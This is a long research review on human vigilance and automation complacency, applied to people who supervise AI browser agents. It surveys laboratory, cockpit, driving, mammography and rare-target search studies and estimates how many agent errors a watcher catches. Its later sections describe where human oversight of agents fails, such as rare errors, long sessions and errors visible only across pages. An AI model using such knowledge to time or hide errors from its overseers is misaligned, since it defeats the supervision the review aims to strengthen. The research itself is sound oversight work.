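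If mental resources run out during a watch, having more to check should speed up the decline. Someone who compares the brand, size, price and quantity of every product with a remembered list should get worse faster than someone who checks only the quantity. The safest design would then give the watcher very little to check.

### Mindlessness and mind-wandering

Other researchers think that watching is too easy to hold people's attention. They argue that monotony bores people, who then continue the task automatically. In the mind-wandering version of this account, people's attention shifts to their own thoughts, such as plans for the evening.

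People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on. Some experiments have also found that people perform worse on an undemanding task than when they have two tasks at once. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew simulated landing approaches. The researchers interrupted them at set times to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when automation did more of the flying and they had nothing to do. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated things rather than planning the rest of the flight.

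The evidence for depletion weakens the boredom account. If boredom were the whole problem, making a task harder should reduce the decline, but it often makes it worse. Reports of wandering thoughts also don't show which came first. People may miss signals because their minds have wandered, or their minds may wander because they have already given up on the task.

For a live view, this account leads to nearly the opposite advice from the depletion account. A somewhat harder task should help, as long as it keeps the watcher involved. For example, typing in the quantity of each product as the agent adds it would be extra work, but it would make it difficult to think about something else while watching.

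### Failing control over attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two accounts in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), a year before they challenged the sensitivity findings. They proposed that a person's mental resources stay constant throughout a watch. The mind wanders by default, and people need executive control to keep their resources on the task. As time passes, that control weakens and more of the resources go to other thoughts.

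This can explain why performance often declines more on harder tasks, even though resources don't run out. A hard task needs nearly all of a person's resources, so performance drops as soon as mind-wandering uses some of them, while an easy task leaves enough to spare that a little mind-wandering does no harm.

There is little direct evidence for the theory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which people whose executive control declined more also tended to lose more vigilance, but the correlation was small. Another study found no decline in executive control. The theory also has to explain why control weakens if resources are constant. The proposed explanation is that people adopt less effortful strategies once they learn that signals are rare, which Hemmerich and colleagues consider rather abstract.

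Suppose the live view displays the question "Are you still checking quantities?" forty minutes into a session. The question should restore detection almost immediately if the watcher's attentional resources are intact and have only drifted from the task, but it should do little if those resources are depleted. It would have to leave out the details of the order, because otherwise an improvement might only mean that the watcher had forgotten what they asked for.

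### Opportunity cost

Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that mental effort is the feeling of a cost, mostly the opportunity cost of not using the same mental capacity for something else. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their definition but argues against it as an account of what effort feels like. On Kurzban's account, people on watch keep weighing the benefit of watching against the alternatives, often without being aware of it. When nothing happens on the screen for half an hour, the alternatives start to seem more worthwhile.

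The best support comes from experiments that change how much people care. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two new studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline in performance and the increases in mind-wandering and use of other media. Smilek has a stake in the outcome, having co-developed the resource-control theory, but simple exhaustion doesn't easily explain the findings. The benefit of feedback in the 18-minute experiment also fits a motivational explanation, although feedback could also have worked as a short break or corrected people's expectations.

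Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improved vigilance only briefly, which is a problem for the theory because a reward that is still on offer should keep motivating people. The theory is also difficult to disprove because researchers rarely measure how much people value the alternatives. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists other drawbacks that people might be weighing, including the energy effort takes and its intrinsic unpleasantness. With so many possible drawbacks, almost any decline can look like a rational decision. Peter Hancock puts more of the blame on the experimenters, who impose the watch.

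The theory's clearest prediction is that a watcher with a phone within reach should decline faster than one without, even if the phone never rings. The phone raises the value of looking away, though it doesn't make the agent's screen harder to read or use up mental resources while it lies on the table. Claypoole and colleagues had their students switch off their phones and hand over their watches before the task began. Someone supervising an agent at home usually has a phone and other browser tabs available, so if the theory is right, laboratory results like theirs probably understate how quickly that person stops watching.

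## Does the decline appear with automation and in real jobs?

A browser agent does a job the user would otherwise have to do and usually gets it right, which gives the user a reason to trust it and look away. People watching Mackworth's clock had no such reason, because the clock did no useful work. In the early 1990s, psychologists used simulated cockpits to study how people monitor machines that usually work.

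### Three jobs in a simulated cockpit

Raja Parasuraman ran the best-known of these experiments at the Catholic University of America. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version in which 24 adults each did three jobs at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored four gauges for faults. A computer did most of the monitoring for them.

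Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, at unpredictable times. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off center and press the key for that gauge. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

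For six participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for another six it caught 9 of the 16. For the other twelve, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the next 11 blocks, the people whose automation varied caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Their detection rate was above 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with steady automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to detect all 16 faults themselves. The steady group then improved but did not catch up.

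*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes of automation. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the faults that the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so the faults were easy enough to see. Gouraud and colleagues add that people caught over 70% of them when they monitored the gauges without automation.

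Not every experiment found this effect. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, a computer helped some people spot possible conflicts between aircraft, but it occasionally failed. The researchers expected these people to be less alert and to detect less than people without the help, but the results did not support that.

The cockpit experiments were also small. Within the steady group, results did not differ significantly whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven. The researchers concluded that the number of faults left for the person did not explain the results, but with only six people at each level, they could have overlooked quite a large effect. Even the better automation missed one fault in eight, whereas an agent that makes one wrong click in sixty is right more than 98% of the time. The researchers could only speculate that people would also monitor such reliable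 automation badly.

### Complacency and time on task

Parasuraman and his colleagues called the steady group's problem complacency, which means checking automation less than its failure rate warrants, usually after it has worked well. The participants had three jobs to do at once, and they neglected the one the computer seemed to be handling. To explain why steadiness mattered, the researchers borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early judgment of a device and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. Automation that gets noticeably worse every other block keeps giving people reason to revise that judgment.

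The vigilance decrement is a decline caused by time on task. Both groups spent the same two hours on the experiment, so time on task cannot explain why one did much worse than the other. The group with varying automation even improved over the first few blocks.

Several comparisons could show which of the two is at work:

| Comparison | If complacency causes the misses | If time on task causes the misses |
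|---|---|---|
| Steady or varying reliability, with watches of equal length | More misses with steady reliability | No difference |
| Monitoring alone or alongside other jobs | More misses alongside other jobs | Detection falls even when monitoring is the only job |
| Before or after a break, with no new failures | Little recovery | Recovery |
| One failure, early or late in a faultless run | More misses when it comes late | More misses when it comes late |

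The cockpit experiments made the first two comparisons, and both pointed to complacency. Mackworth's half-hour break, which fully restored performance, is an example of the third, although his clock gave people no record of success to rely on. The last comparison cannot separate the two causes, because a late failure follows both a longer watch and a longer run of success.

Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency can carry over from earlier sessions. A user starting a new session has spent no time on task, but may already be complacent after watching the agent order groceries correctly for two months.

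A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Operator made errors in 13 of 100 tasks when OpenAI tested it without safeguards. If an agent made errors at that rate, independently across tasks, about half of its users would see none in their first five tasks (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and about 6% would see none in their first twenty.

Looking away is not always complacent, though. Someone who doesn't check the milk while the agent shops, because they plan to read the order summary, may be using their time sensibly. Researchers can't call people complacent based on a low detection rate alone. They also need a standard for how often people should have checked. The cockpit participants were following instructions when they prioritized the joystick and fuel tasks. They still missed faults they were supposed to catch, so the experiments show that steady automation impairs monitoring,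 even if the participants weren't complacent.

More training may not solve that problem. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

Accident and incident reports tend to mix the two causes. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of a NASA database in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. A crew that has spent hours on autopilot has been watching all that time and has also seen the autopilot work, so the reports can't show how much each contributed. Competing tasks are sometimes easier to identify. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines crash in which the crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly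 descending.

### One failure in a long run

In the cockpit experiments, the automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes, while an agent may make one error in an hour, or none. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested something closer to that in 1996, with automation that failed only once, either early or late in the session. People were less likely to notice the failure when it came late.

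This is the closest laboratory equivalent to the twelve cartons of milk, and it suggests that a user is less likely to catch the error at the end of a long order than at the beginning. But it belongs in the last row of the table, so it can't show whether the user would be tired of watching or too sure of the agent. An experiment could test this by giving people a break just before the late failure. If they noticed it as often as others noticed an early one, time on task would be the better explanation.

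Experiments with a single failure also need many participants, because each person provides only one hit or miss, whereas Mackworth could count a dozen from one person in half an hour. If 75% of people notice an early failure and 50% notice a late one, researchers would need almost 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

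### Partly automated driving

Partly automated cars have brought the cockpit problem to ordinary drivers. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system can't cope. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes this as a change from operating the system to supervising it. The driver is much like someone watching an agent's live screen with a Stop button, but has less time to react.

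Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested whether such drivers show a vigilance decrement in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). People in a simulated automated car monitored the road for hazards that the automation might not detect. They found 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. A driver who detected 80% of hazards at first would have detected 56% by the end. That loss of 24 percentage points is more than twice the average loss that Teichner found in laboratory watches.

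The same team ran a second experiment with a 40-minute drive. They made monitoring harder for some people by varying how many events they had to check and how predictable a hazard's location was. Detection was worse when monitoring was more demanding, and it declined over time. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) puts the decline at up to 21% after 40 minutes. The drivers rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, even though the car was doing the driving. Greenlee said in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers were clearly not staying alert and that the problem "gets worse as time passes."

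These experiments are better evidence than the cockpit studies that time on task affects performance. Looking for hazards was the drivers' main job rather than one of three tasks, and hazards appeared both early and late, not just once after a long faultless run. Still, a decline during an automated drive does not show that the automation caused it, since people who drive themselves may also become less alert.

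McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. They left out studies that gave drivers a second task such as using a phone, or allowed them to choose one. The experiments that looked for a change during the drive had mixed results:

| What the drivers responded to | Drivers | Length of drive | Change during the automated drive |
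|---|---|---|---|
| A vibration, on a real highway | 22 | 60 minutes | Slower in the second half |
| 15 critical events, such as a hazard or a failure of the automation | 22 | 40 minutes | Slower |
| 10 critical events | 25 | 10 minutes | Slower |
| One critical event | 24 | 2, 5 or 10 minutes | Slower |
| Red cars | 22 | 40 minutes | No significant change |
| One of two kinds of signal | 20 | 42.5 minutes | No consistent change |

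In the experiment with ten critical events, the drivers also had to report a certain billboard. These reports became slower too, but not significantly. The measure may therefore matter as much as the length of the drive. McWilliams and Ward suggest that frequent signals could keep drivers alert, which would hide the decline the signals are meant to detect.

The review often treats slower reactions under automation than in manual driving as a vigilance decrement. In one experiment with 168 people, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car, and drivers who had been supervising the automation reacted later than those who had been driving manually. But manual drivers already have their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedal, so some of the delay may have nothing to do with attention. The comparison also doesn't show whether the supervisors' reactions slowed over time or were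 slower from the start.

*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' brain responses to sounds during drives of about five minutes. The responses were weaker when the car was partly automated than when people drove themselves, which the researchers interpreted as less attention to the sounds. Partial automation may therefore make drivers less attentive even on drives short enough to avoid much of the decline over time.

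Experiments also present critical events far more often than drivers normally face them. Fifteen in 40 minutes is one every two minutes and 40 seconds. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of a more highly automated car on real roads, which needed the driver to act once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. Such events, like an agent's errors, are too rare to plot a curve of performance over time. Nine of the 20 papers used a single critical event. This avoids the unrealistic frequency, but the automation's record of success grows with time on task, so the two effects can't be separated. Molloy and Parasuraman's design had the same problem.

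### Security desks and control rooms

The work of network security analysts looks more like watching an agent. They monitor a screen of mostly harmless alerts for the few that indicate an attack. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that even trained, motivated analysts can start to get worse at this in under 20 minutes. It also describes attacks that exploit this by flooding the screen with harmless alerts until the analysts become less attentive.

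The estimate of 20 minutes comes from an experiment in which 20 military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute watches. They looked for three suspicious network addresses that they had memorized and monitored a traffic graph in case it crossed a red line. Their detection declined, and their blinking and pupil size changed with it. A user checking an agent's work against a remembered shopping list is doing a similar task, but won't know in advance what an error will look like.

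Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the task represents an analyst's job. It left out most of the skills analysts need, such as working out what an attacker is doing, and it lasted only 40 minutes, compared with a working day of more than ten hours. They suggest the task may even have been a welcome rest. They searched for experimental tasks that imitate an analyst's console and found only three, so there is little evidence about how detection changes over a real shift.

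Air traffic controllers have a similar role when software handles most of their work. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of professional controllers during simulated traffic, including a mostly automated scenario that they supervised for 45 minutes. The signs of falling vigilance were much the same as in students who had done a simple reaction-time task, and a computer could classify the controllers' level of vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. Professionals' attention therefore seems to fade in a recognizable way, but brain signals do not measure how many conflicts between aircraft a controller would miss.

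### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock blames experimenters for much of the decrement and calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Outside the laboratory, people usually stop looking at something when they lose interest in it, but participants in a vigilance experiment have to keep watching. The experimenter decides what they watch, for how long and on what kind of display, and then records a failure of attention. On this view, the decrement comes more from giving people badly designed work they did not choose than from a limit of the human mind. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* cites Hancock in listing hard-to-use displays among the conditions that contribute to the decrement.

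Wartime radar crews missed submarines before any psychologist tested them, so the problem predates the experiments. This does not refute Hancock, because someone else had assigned the crews their shifts and poor displays. The drivers and cyber defenders in these experiments also watched under conditions that someone else had set.

A fairer test would separate the effect of choosing when to watch from the effect of watching itself. Researchers could let one person open an agent's live view at will and require a second person to watch the same stretches at the same times. If the second person caught fewer errors, the loss would come from having no choice, since both had seen the same things for equally long. Watch mode took away some of that choice because the agent stopped when the user left the page.

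### A real job without the decline

Breast cancer screening ought to produce a vigilance decrement. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a trial in the British screening program, describes the work as skilled, pressured and repetitive, but often not intellectually challenging. Specialists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in batches of 30 to 50 women, typically without a break, averaging two women a minute. Two people read each woman's images separately, and if both go through the batch in the same order, both may perform worst on the same women's images. The trial's designers hoped that reversing the order for one of them would help catch more cancers.

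At that pace, a batch takes 15 to 25 minutes. The exponential curve based on Teichner's averages predicts a loss of 5 to 7 percentage points in that time. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a large study of experts reading mammograms, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found no fall in cancer detection as the experts went through a batch.

Earlier research on radiologists was much smaller. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) combined six experiments, each with 8 to 22 participants and image sets containing more abnormalities than a radiologist would normally see. The 2024 result is stronger evidence about real work, and it seriously weakens the claim that detection always falls within half an hour.

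However, it doesn't show that readers find nearly all cancers. Detection can stay level at 95% or at 70%, and people may miss rare targets as often at the start of a batch as at the end.

### What could explain the difference

Hancock's argument does not easily account for the mammography result. The readers work through batches that someone else assembled, typically without a break, which is close to an imposed watch. They may find the work more meaningful than watching a clock hand, but the radar crews also had good reasons to care about theirs.

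Expertise is another possible explanation, since mammogram readers have years of training and most people in the driving and cockpit experiments had little practice at supervising automation. But radar operators were also well trained, and experts become complacent about automation too. Long practice did protect people in Fisk and Schneider's experiments, so skill could help on a particular task.

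The shorter watching time is a less convincing explanation. A batch is much shorter than a two-hour session at Mackworth's clock, but some of the driving experiments found slower reactions within ten minutes.

The difference most plausibly lies in what the work requires between signals. A mammogram reader has to decide and record whether each woman should return for more tests. A driver in an automated car can go for miles without doing anything, and the car behaves the same whether or not the driver has checked the road. If a reader's attention lapses, the undecided case is still on the screen when it returns, but by the time a driver's attention returns, a hazard may be gone or already too close.

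Readers also judge the images themselves, without a machine whose weeks of correct answers could make them complacent. They know that a colleague will read the same images, which could tempt them to take less care, but their cancer detection didn't fall during a batch.

These explanations are inferences from comparing jobs that differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. A direct experiment could show two groups the same mammograms at the same pace, asking one group to record a decision on every mammogram and the other to respond only when they saw a cancer. If detection declined only in the second group, having to decide on every mammogram would be what had protected the first.

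Watching an agent's live view is more like monitoring an automated car than reading mammograms. The screen changes whether or not the user has read it, requires no response while the agent is working, and shows a machine that is usually right. Claude's manual mode, which in the newer side panel requires approval before every action, is closer to reading a batch of mammograms because the agent waits for an answer at each step. But the user only has to agree with a judgment the agent has already made, whereas a mammogram reader forms one from scratch.

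## Why are rare errors missed from the first minute?

Detection can hold steady through a watch, as it did for the mammogram readers, and still be low from the start. Rarity is one possible reason. People who search images for a target miss it more often when few images contain one. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images with a target, much like signal probability in vigilance research. The effect can appear even when people look for rare and common targets over the same period, so it doesn't require a long watch.

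### Searching for rare tools

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. To test whether rarity affects accuracy, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, see-through photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

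Wolfe and colleagues blamed early quitting. In this kind of search, people decide when to give up and answer "no". If "no" is nearly always correct, they give up sooner, sometimes before they have looked at the target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes supporting evidence from an eye-tracking experiment with targets in 10% of displays. In 76% of the misses, people had never looked at the target. In the rest, they had looked at it but not reported it.

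Haste is only part of the explanation. In a 2007 study with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe and a larger team gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down, but their miss rates remained fairly high. The team concluded that rarity also makes people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, put the usual miss rate at 30% to 40% when targets appear in 1% or 2% of displays.

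In another simulated baggage search, people raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010). People did not rush their "yes" responses, so the false alarms are better explained by their needing less evidence to say "yes" than by haste.

### Slips of the hand

Some of the misses in these experiments may have happened after people had seen the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects and press one key if a tool was present and another if it was absent. Half of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

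| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without their corrections, the people with the extra key missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the other group. They must have realized just after answering that many of these answers were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and couldn't stop their hand in time.

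This also complicates the evidence for a criterion shift. Calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates of the group without corrections, d′ is about 3.7 whether tools are common or rare, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. These values suggest that only willingness to report changed, even though some of the misses were slips of the hand. The calculation is rough because the false-alarm rate for the rarest tools is based on only about six false alarms among ten people.

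In more difficult searches, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when researchers forced them to slow down and let them correct their answers. Slips probably explain much of the effect in quick, easy searches, but not all of it in harder ones.

### When there is no "absent" key

Someone watching an agent doesn't press a key to confirm that each action is harmless, so they can't press it out of habit. They also can't end the search early by answering "no", although they can look away. If habitual keypresses and early quitting were the only causes of the prevalence effect, it should largely disappear in this kind of monitoring.

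In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) tested this with 35 disks that kept changing color. Occasionally, one turned green for about two seconds, and people had to press a key before it changed again. Each person completed two 15-minute sessions, one with 60 green disks and the other with 10. When green disks were rare, people missed a larger share of them and responded more slowly to the ones they caught.

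Chan and Chan ran another experiment to check whether people had missed more targets because they were less alert in the session where less happened. They mixed two kinds of target, a color and an orientation, in the same session, with 60 of one and 10 of the other. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer. Time on task and general alertness cannot explain the difference, because people were looking for both kinds over the same 15 minutes.

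The mixed sessions are better evidence than the tool searches for separating the starting level from the decline. Fleck and Mitroff, for example, used 1,000 displays for the rarest tools and 200 at each of the other frequencies, so people looking for rare tools also searched for longer. But the mixed sessions had only ten rare targets in 15 minutes, too few to measure what happens in the first minute.

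Chan and Chan also asked participants to report occasional flashes of the whole screen. Participants did this about equally well whether the search targets were rare or frequent, which again suggests that rarity did not make them less alert overall. But each session had only seven flashes, and the statistical evidence for no difference was weak.

Becker and colleagues compared still displays with ones in which letters drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. Overall, people found 48% of the targets when targets appeared in 40% of displays or six-second stretches, and 44% when they appeared in 10%. This small drop was about the same for moving and still letters. Movement itself lowered detection more, by about 11 percentage points.

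Becker and colleagues suggest that people examine an item only if it stands out enough, and that it has to stand out more when targets are rare. This would explain the misses without assuming that people quit searching early. People watching the moving letters also seemed to keep their eyes near the middle of the screen and wait for letters to arrive, judging by where they caught the targets. Someone who watches an agent this way could miss a changed quantity at the edge of the page without looking away from the screen.

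### How large the effect is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete estimate, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

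The average is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because many papers did not report enough data. A shift in the calculated criterion can also partly reflect slips like those in the tool search.

The shift was also larger when the experiment told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. In one driving experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some categorization tasks without feedback, the criterion moved in the opposite direction, and people counted more borderline cases as members of the rare category.

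A user watching an agent isn't told after each click whether it was correct, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect on users. They get some feedback later, for example when the right groceries arrive. Caruso and colleagues found too little research on delayed feedback to say how much difference it makes.

Agent errors may also be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, which typically appeared in 2% to 5% of displays. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, who had earlier argued that rare targets are rarely missed, attributed this to players giving low priority to items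 that almost never appeared. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize because players had little practice with them.

Each type of agent error is rarer than errors as a whole. In OpenAI's test of Operator, one task in 100 ended with an email to the wrong person. If each task took 30 actions, that would be one action in 3,000, or 0.03%.

### When silence is the better choice

A careful watcher may ignore weak signs of a rare error, because most odd-looking actions by a reliable agent are harmless and stopping it for each one would waste time. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how much evidence the watcher should require before stopping the agent.

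The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action suggests an error. If an odd brand name is ten times as likely to appear when the agent has made an error as when it hasn't, the ratio is 10. If a share p of actions are errors, the odds that an action is an error are p/(1 − p) before the watcher looks at it. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the watcher looks.

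If the watcher stays silent about an error, they pay the cost of a miss. If they interrupt a harmless action, they pay the cost of a false alarm. Treating correct interruptions and correct silence as free, they should interrupt when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

As errors become rarer, the right-hand side grows, so the best watcher becomes harder to convince.

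In an old count, OpenAI found 13 errors in 100 tasks. Assuming 30 actions per task, that is about 4.3 errors in every 1,000 actions. This is close to the rate of cancer among women in North American breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives as three or four in every 1,000. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the watcher should interrupt only when the evidence is about 230 times as likely to come from an error as from a harmless action.

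The detection rate at this threshold depends on d′, which measures how well the watcher can tell errors from harmless actions. Suppose d′ is 2.5. The natural logarithm of the threshold is 5.44, and dividing it by d′ gives the best criterion, c, of about 2.17. The hit rate is the share of a standard normal curve below d′/2 − c, and the false-alarm rate is the share below −d′/2 − c.

| Watcher's rule | Threshold | c | Errors caught | Needless interruptions in 100 tasks |
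|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor neither answer | 1 | 0 | 89% | 316 |
| Best rule if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 230 | 2.17 | 18% | 1 |
| Best rule if a miss costs 50 times as much | 4.6 | 0.61 | 74% | 94 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a watcher using the best strategy catches only 18% of errors. A more suspicious watcher who sees just as well would catch 89%, but would stop the agent needlessly about three times in every task. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth accepting about one needless interruption per task to catch 74% of errors, even though more than nine in ten interruptions would be mistaken.

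These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Operator's error rate without safeguards applies, each error is one wrong action, and a task has 30 actions.
- Every error is equally easy to recognize, with d′ at 2.5, and the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.
- The watcher judges each action once and separately, and never has an attentional lapse.
- The watcher knows the error rate and both costs, which are the same for every error and every interruption.

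None of this comes from measurements of people watching agents. With sixty actions a task, as in the grocery order, the best watcher would catch about 11% of errors instead of 18% if misses and needless interruptions were equally bad. An error such as ordering twelve cartons of milk instead of two should also be easier to recognize than a d′ of 2.5 implies, if the watcher remembers the order. If d′ were 4, the best watcher could catch 74% of errors even with misses and needless interruptions weighted equally, and would interrupt needlessly only about once in 86 tasks. Making errors clearer would therefore help watchers catch more of them without the constant interruptions that come with greater suspicion.

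People may not weigh the consequences of errors according to the formula. In an experiment reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, some targets earned larger rewards than others. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but frequency influenced them more than reward when the two conflicted. By analogy, someone who knows that a misdirected email would be serious might still look mainly for the mistakes they see most often.

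A user with long experience of a reliable agent can require strong evidence of an error from the first click, so their detection rate starts low. A new user who relaxes only after a few correct orders would make the same adjustment later, so their detection rate would appear to decline over time.

### Rarity and time on task together

*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) measured how rarity and time on task combine. Dots moved along visible tracks toward an object at the center of a screen and normally turned away before reaching it. When a dot of the relevant color failed to turn, people had about 0.4 seconds to prevent a collision by pressing a button.

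The 21 participants worked for about half an hour with frequent targets (half of the relevant dots failed to turn) and about half an hour with rare targets (only 6% failed to turn). Each half hour consisted of 15 blocks of 110 seconds.

| | Missed in the first block | Missed in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets (50%) | 29% | about 17% |
| Rare targets (6%) | 40% | 76% |

The gap grew from 11 percentage points to almost 60. With frequent targets, people improved over the first five blocks and then stayed at about the same level. When targets were rare, they missed more as time passed and responded more slowly to the ones they caught. Half an hour of the task therefore did not by itself make people worse.

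The difference in the first block is less certain. Each person saw only two rare targets per block, so the 40% and the 76% are each based on just 42 targets. The evidence for a difference became convincing only from the fourth block, after about five and a half minutes of watching. The steady rise across blocks makes the 76% more credible than a single score would be.

Changing expectations could again explain part of the rise, since everyone had practiced with frequent targets before the experiment began.

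Growing reluctance to respond probably isn't the whole explanation, because people also seem to have processed many of the missed dots less well. The researchers recorded brain activity, and before a miss it carried less information about how far the dot was from the center. A computer could use these signals to predict misses with up to 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also had much less to do when targets were rare. They needed to press the button about once every 58 seconds on average, compared with once every 7 seconds when targets were frequent. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of inactivity, and someone watching a reliable agent faces both.

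## What is known about people watching AI agents?

Since 2025, several research teams have studied people who supervise AI agents. These studies are closer to watching an agent's browser than earlier research on monitoring clocks, cockpits or cars. People in them missed many of the agents' mistakes, but none of the teams measured whether people missed more as time passed, and no other published study seems to have done so. The claim that people get worse at watching an agent during a session is therefore an inference from other kinds of monitoring, and its strength depends on how similar those are to watching an agent.

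### How an agent session differs from a laboratory watch

| Typical laboratory watch | Agent session | Probable effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter describes the signal beforehand | The watcher may never have thought of the error | Lower |
| The signal is visible on one display | The error may show only when compared with an earlier screen | Lower |
| Events arrive at a set pace | Some steps take much longer than others | Lower |
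| The events mean nothing outside the task | The watcher knows what the agent is trying to do | Higher |
| A miss costs the participant little | The watcher pays for the mistake | Higher, perhaps only briefly |
| The participant has to keep watching | The watcher may look away | Lower while they are away, unclear once they are back |
| A signal stays a signal | The agent may correct its own error | Lower, because waiting often works |

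The last column is a set of judgments, since nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time with a live agent.

Mackworth's participants knew in advance what a double jump looked like, whereas someone watching an agent may not have decided yet what would count as an error. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause and override. People often didn't mention a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent acting against it. Nobody can look out for that kind of mistake in advance, but watching the agent is one way to discover the preference in time.

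Other errors are invisible on any single screen. Suppose an agent is booking a spa session. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record, on another page, shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 tasks like this to test agents. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless versions, so one page gave them almost no evidence of harm. Two annotators who judged whole tasks never agreed to carry out the harmful version.

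Those annotators judged tasks at their own pace, so their results don't predict how many watchers would stop the booking. They do show that a watcher needs to remember earlier pages. Someone who glanced at their phone while the client's record was on the screen cannot catch the error on the booking page, however closely they look at it. This is successive discrimination, made harder because the watcher doesn't know which facts from earlier pages will matter.

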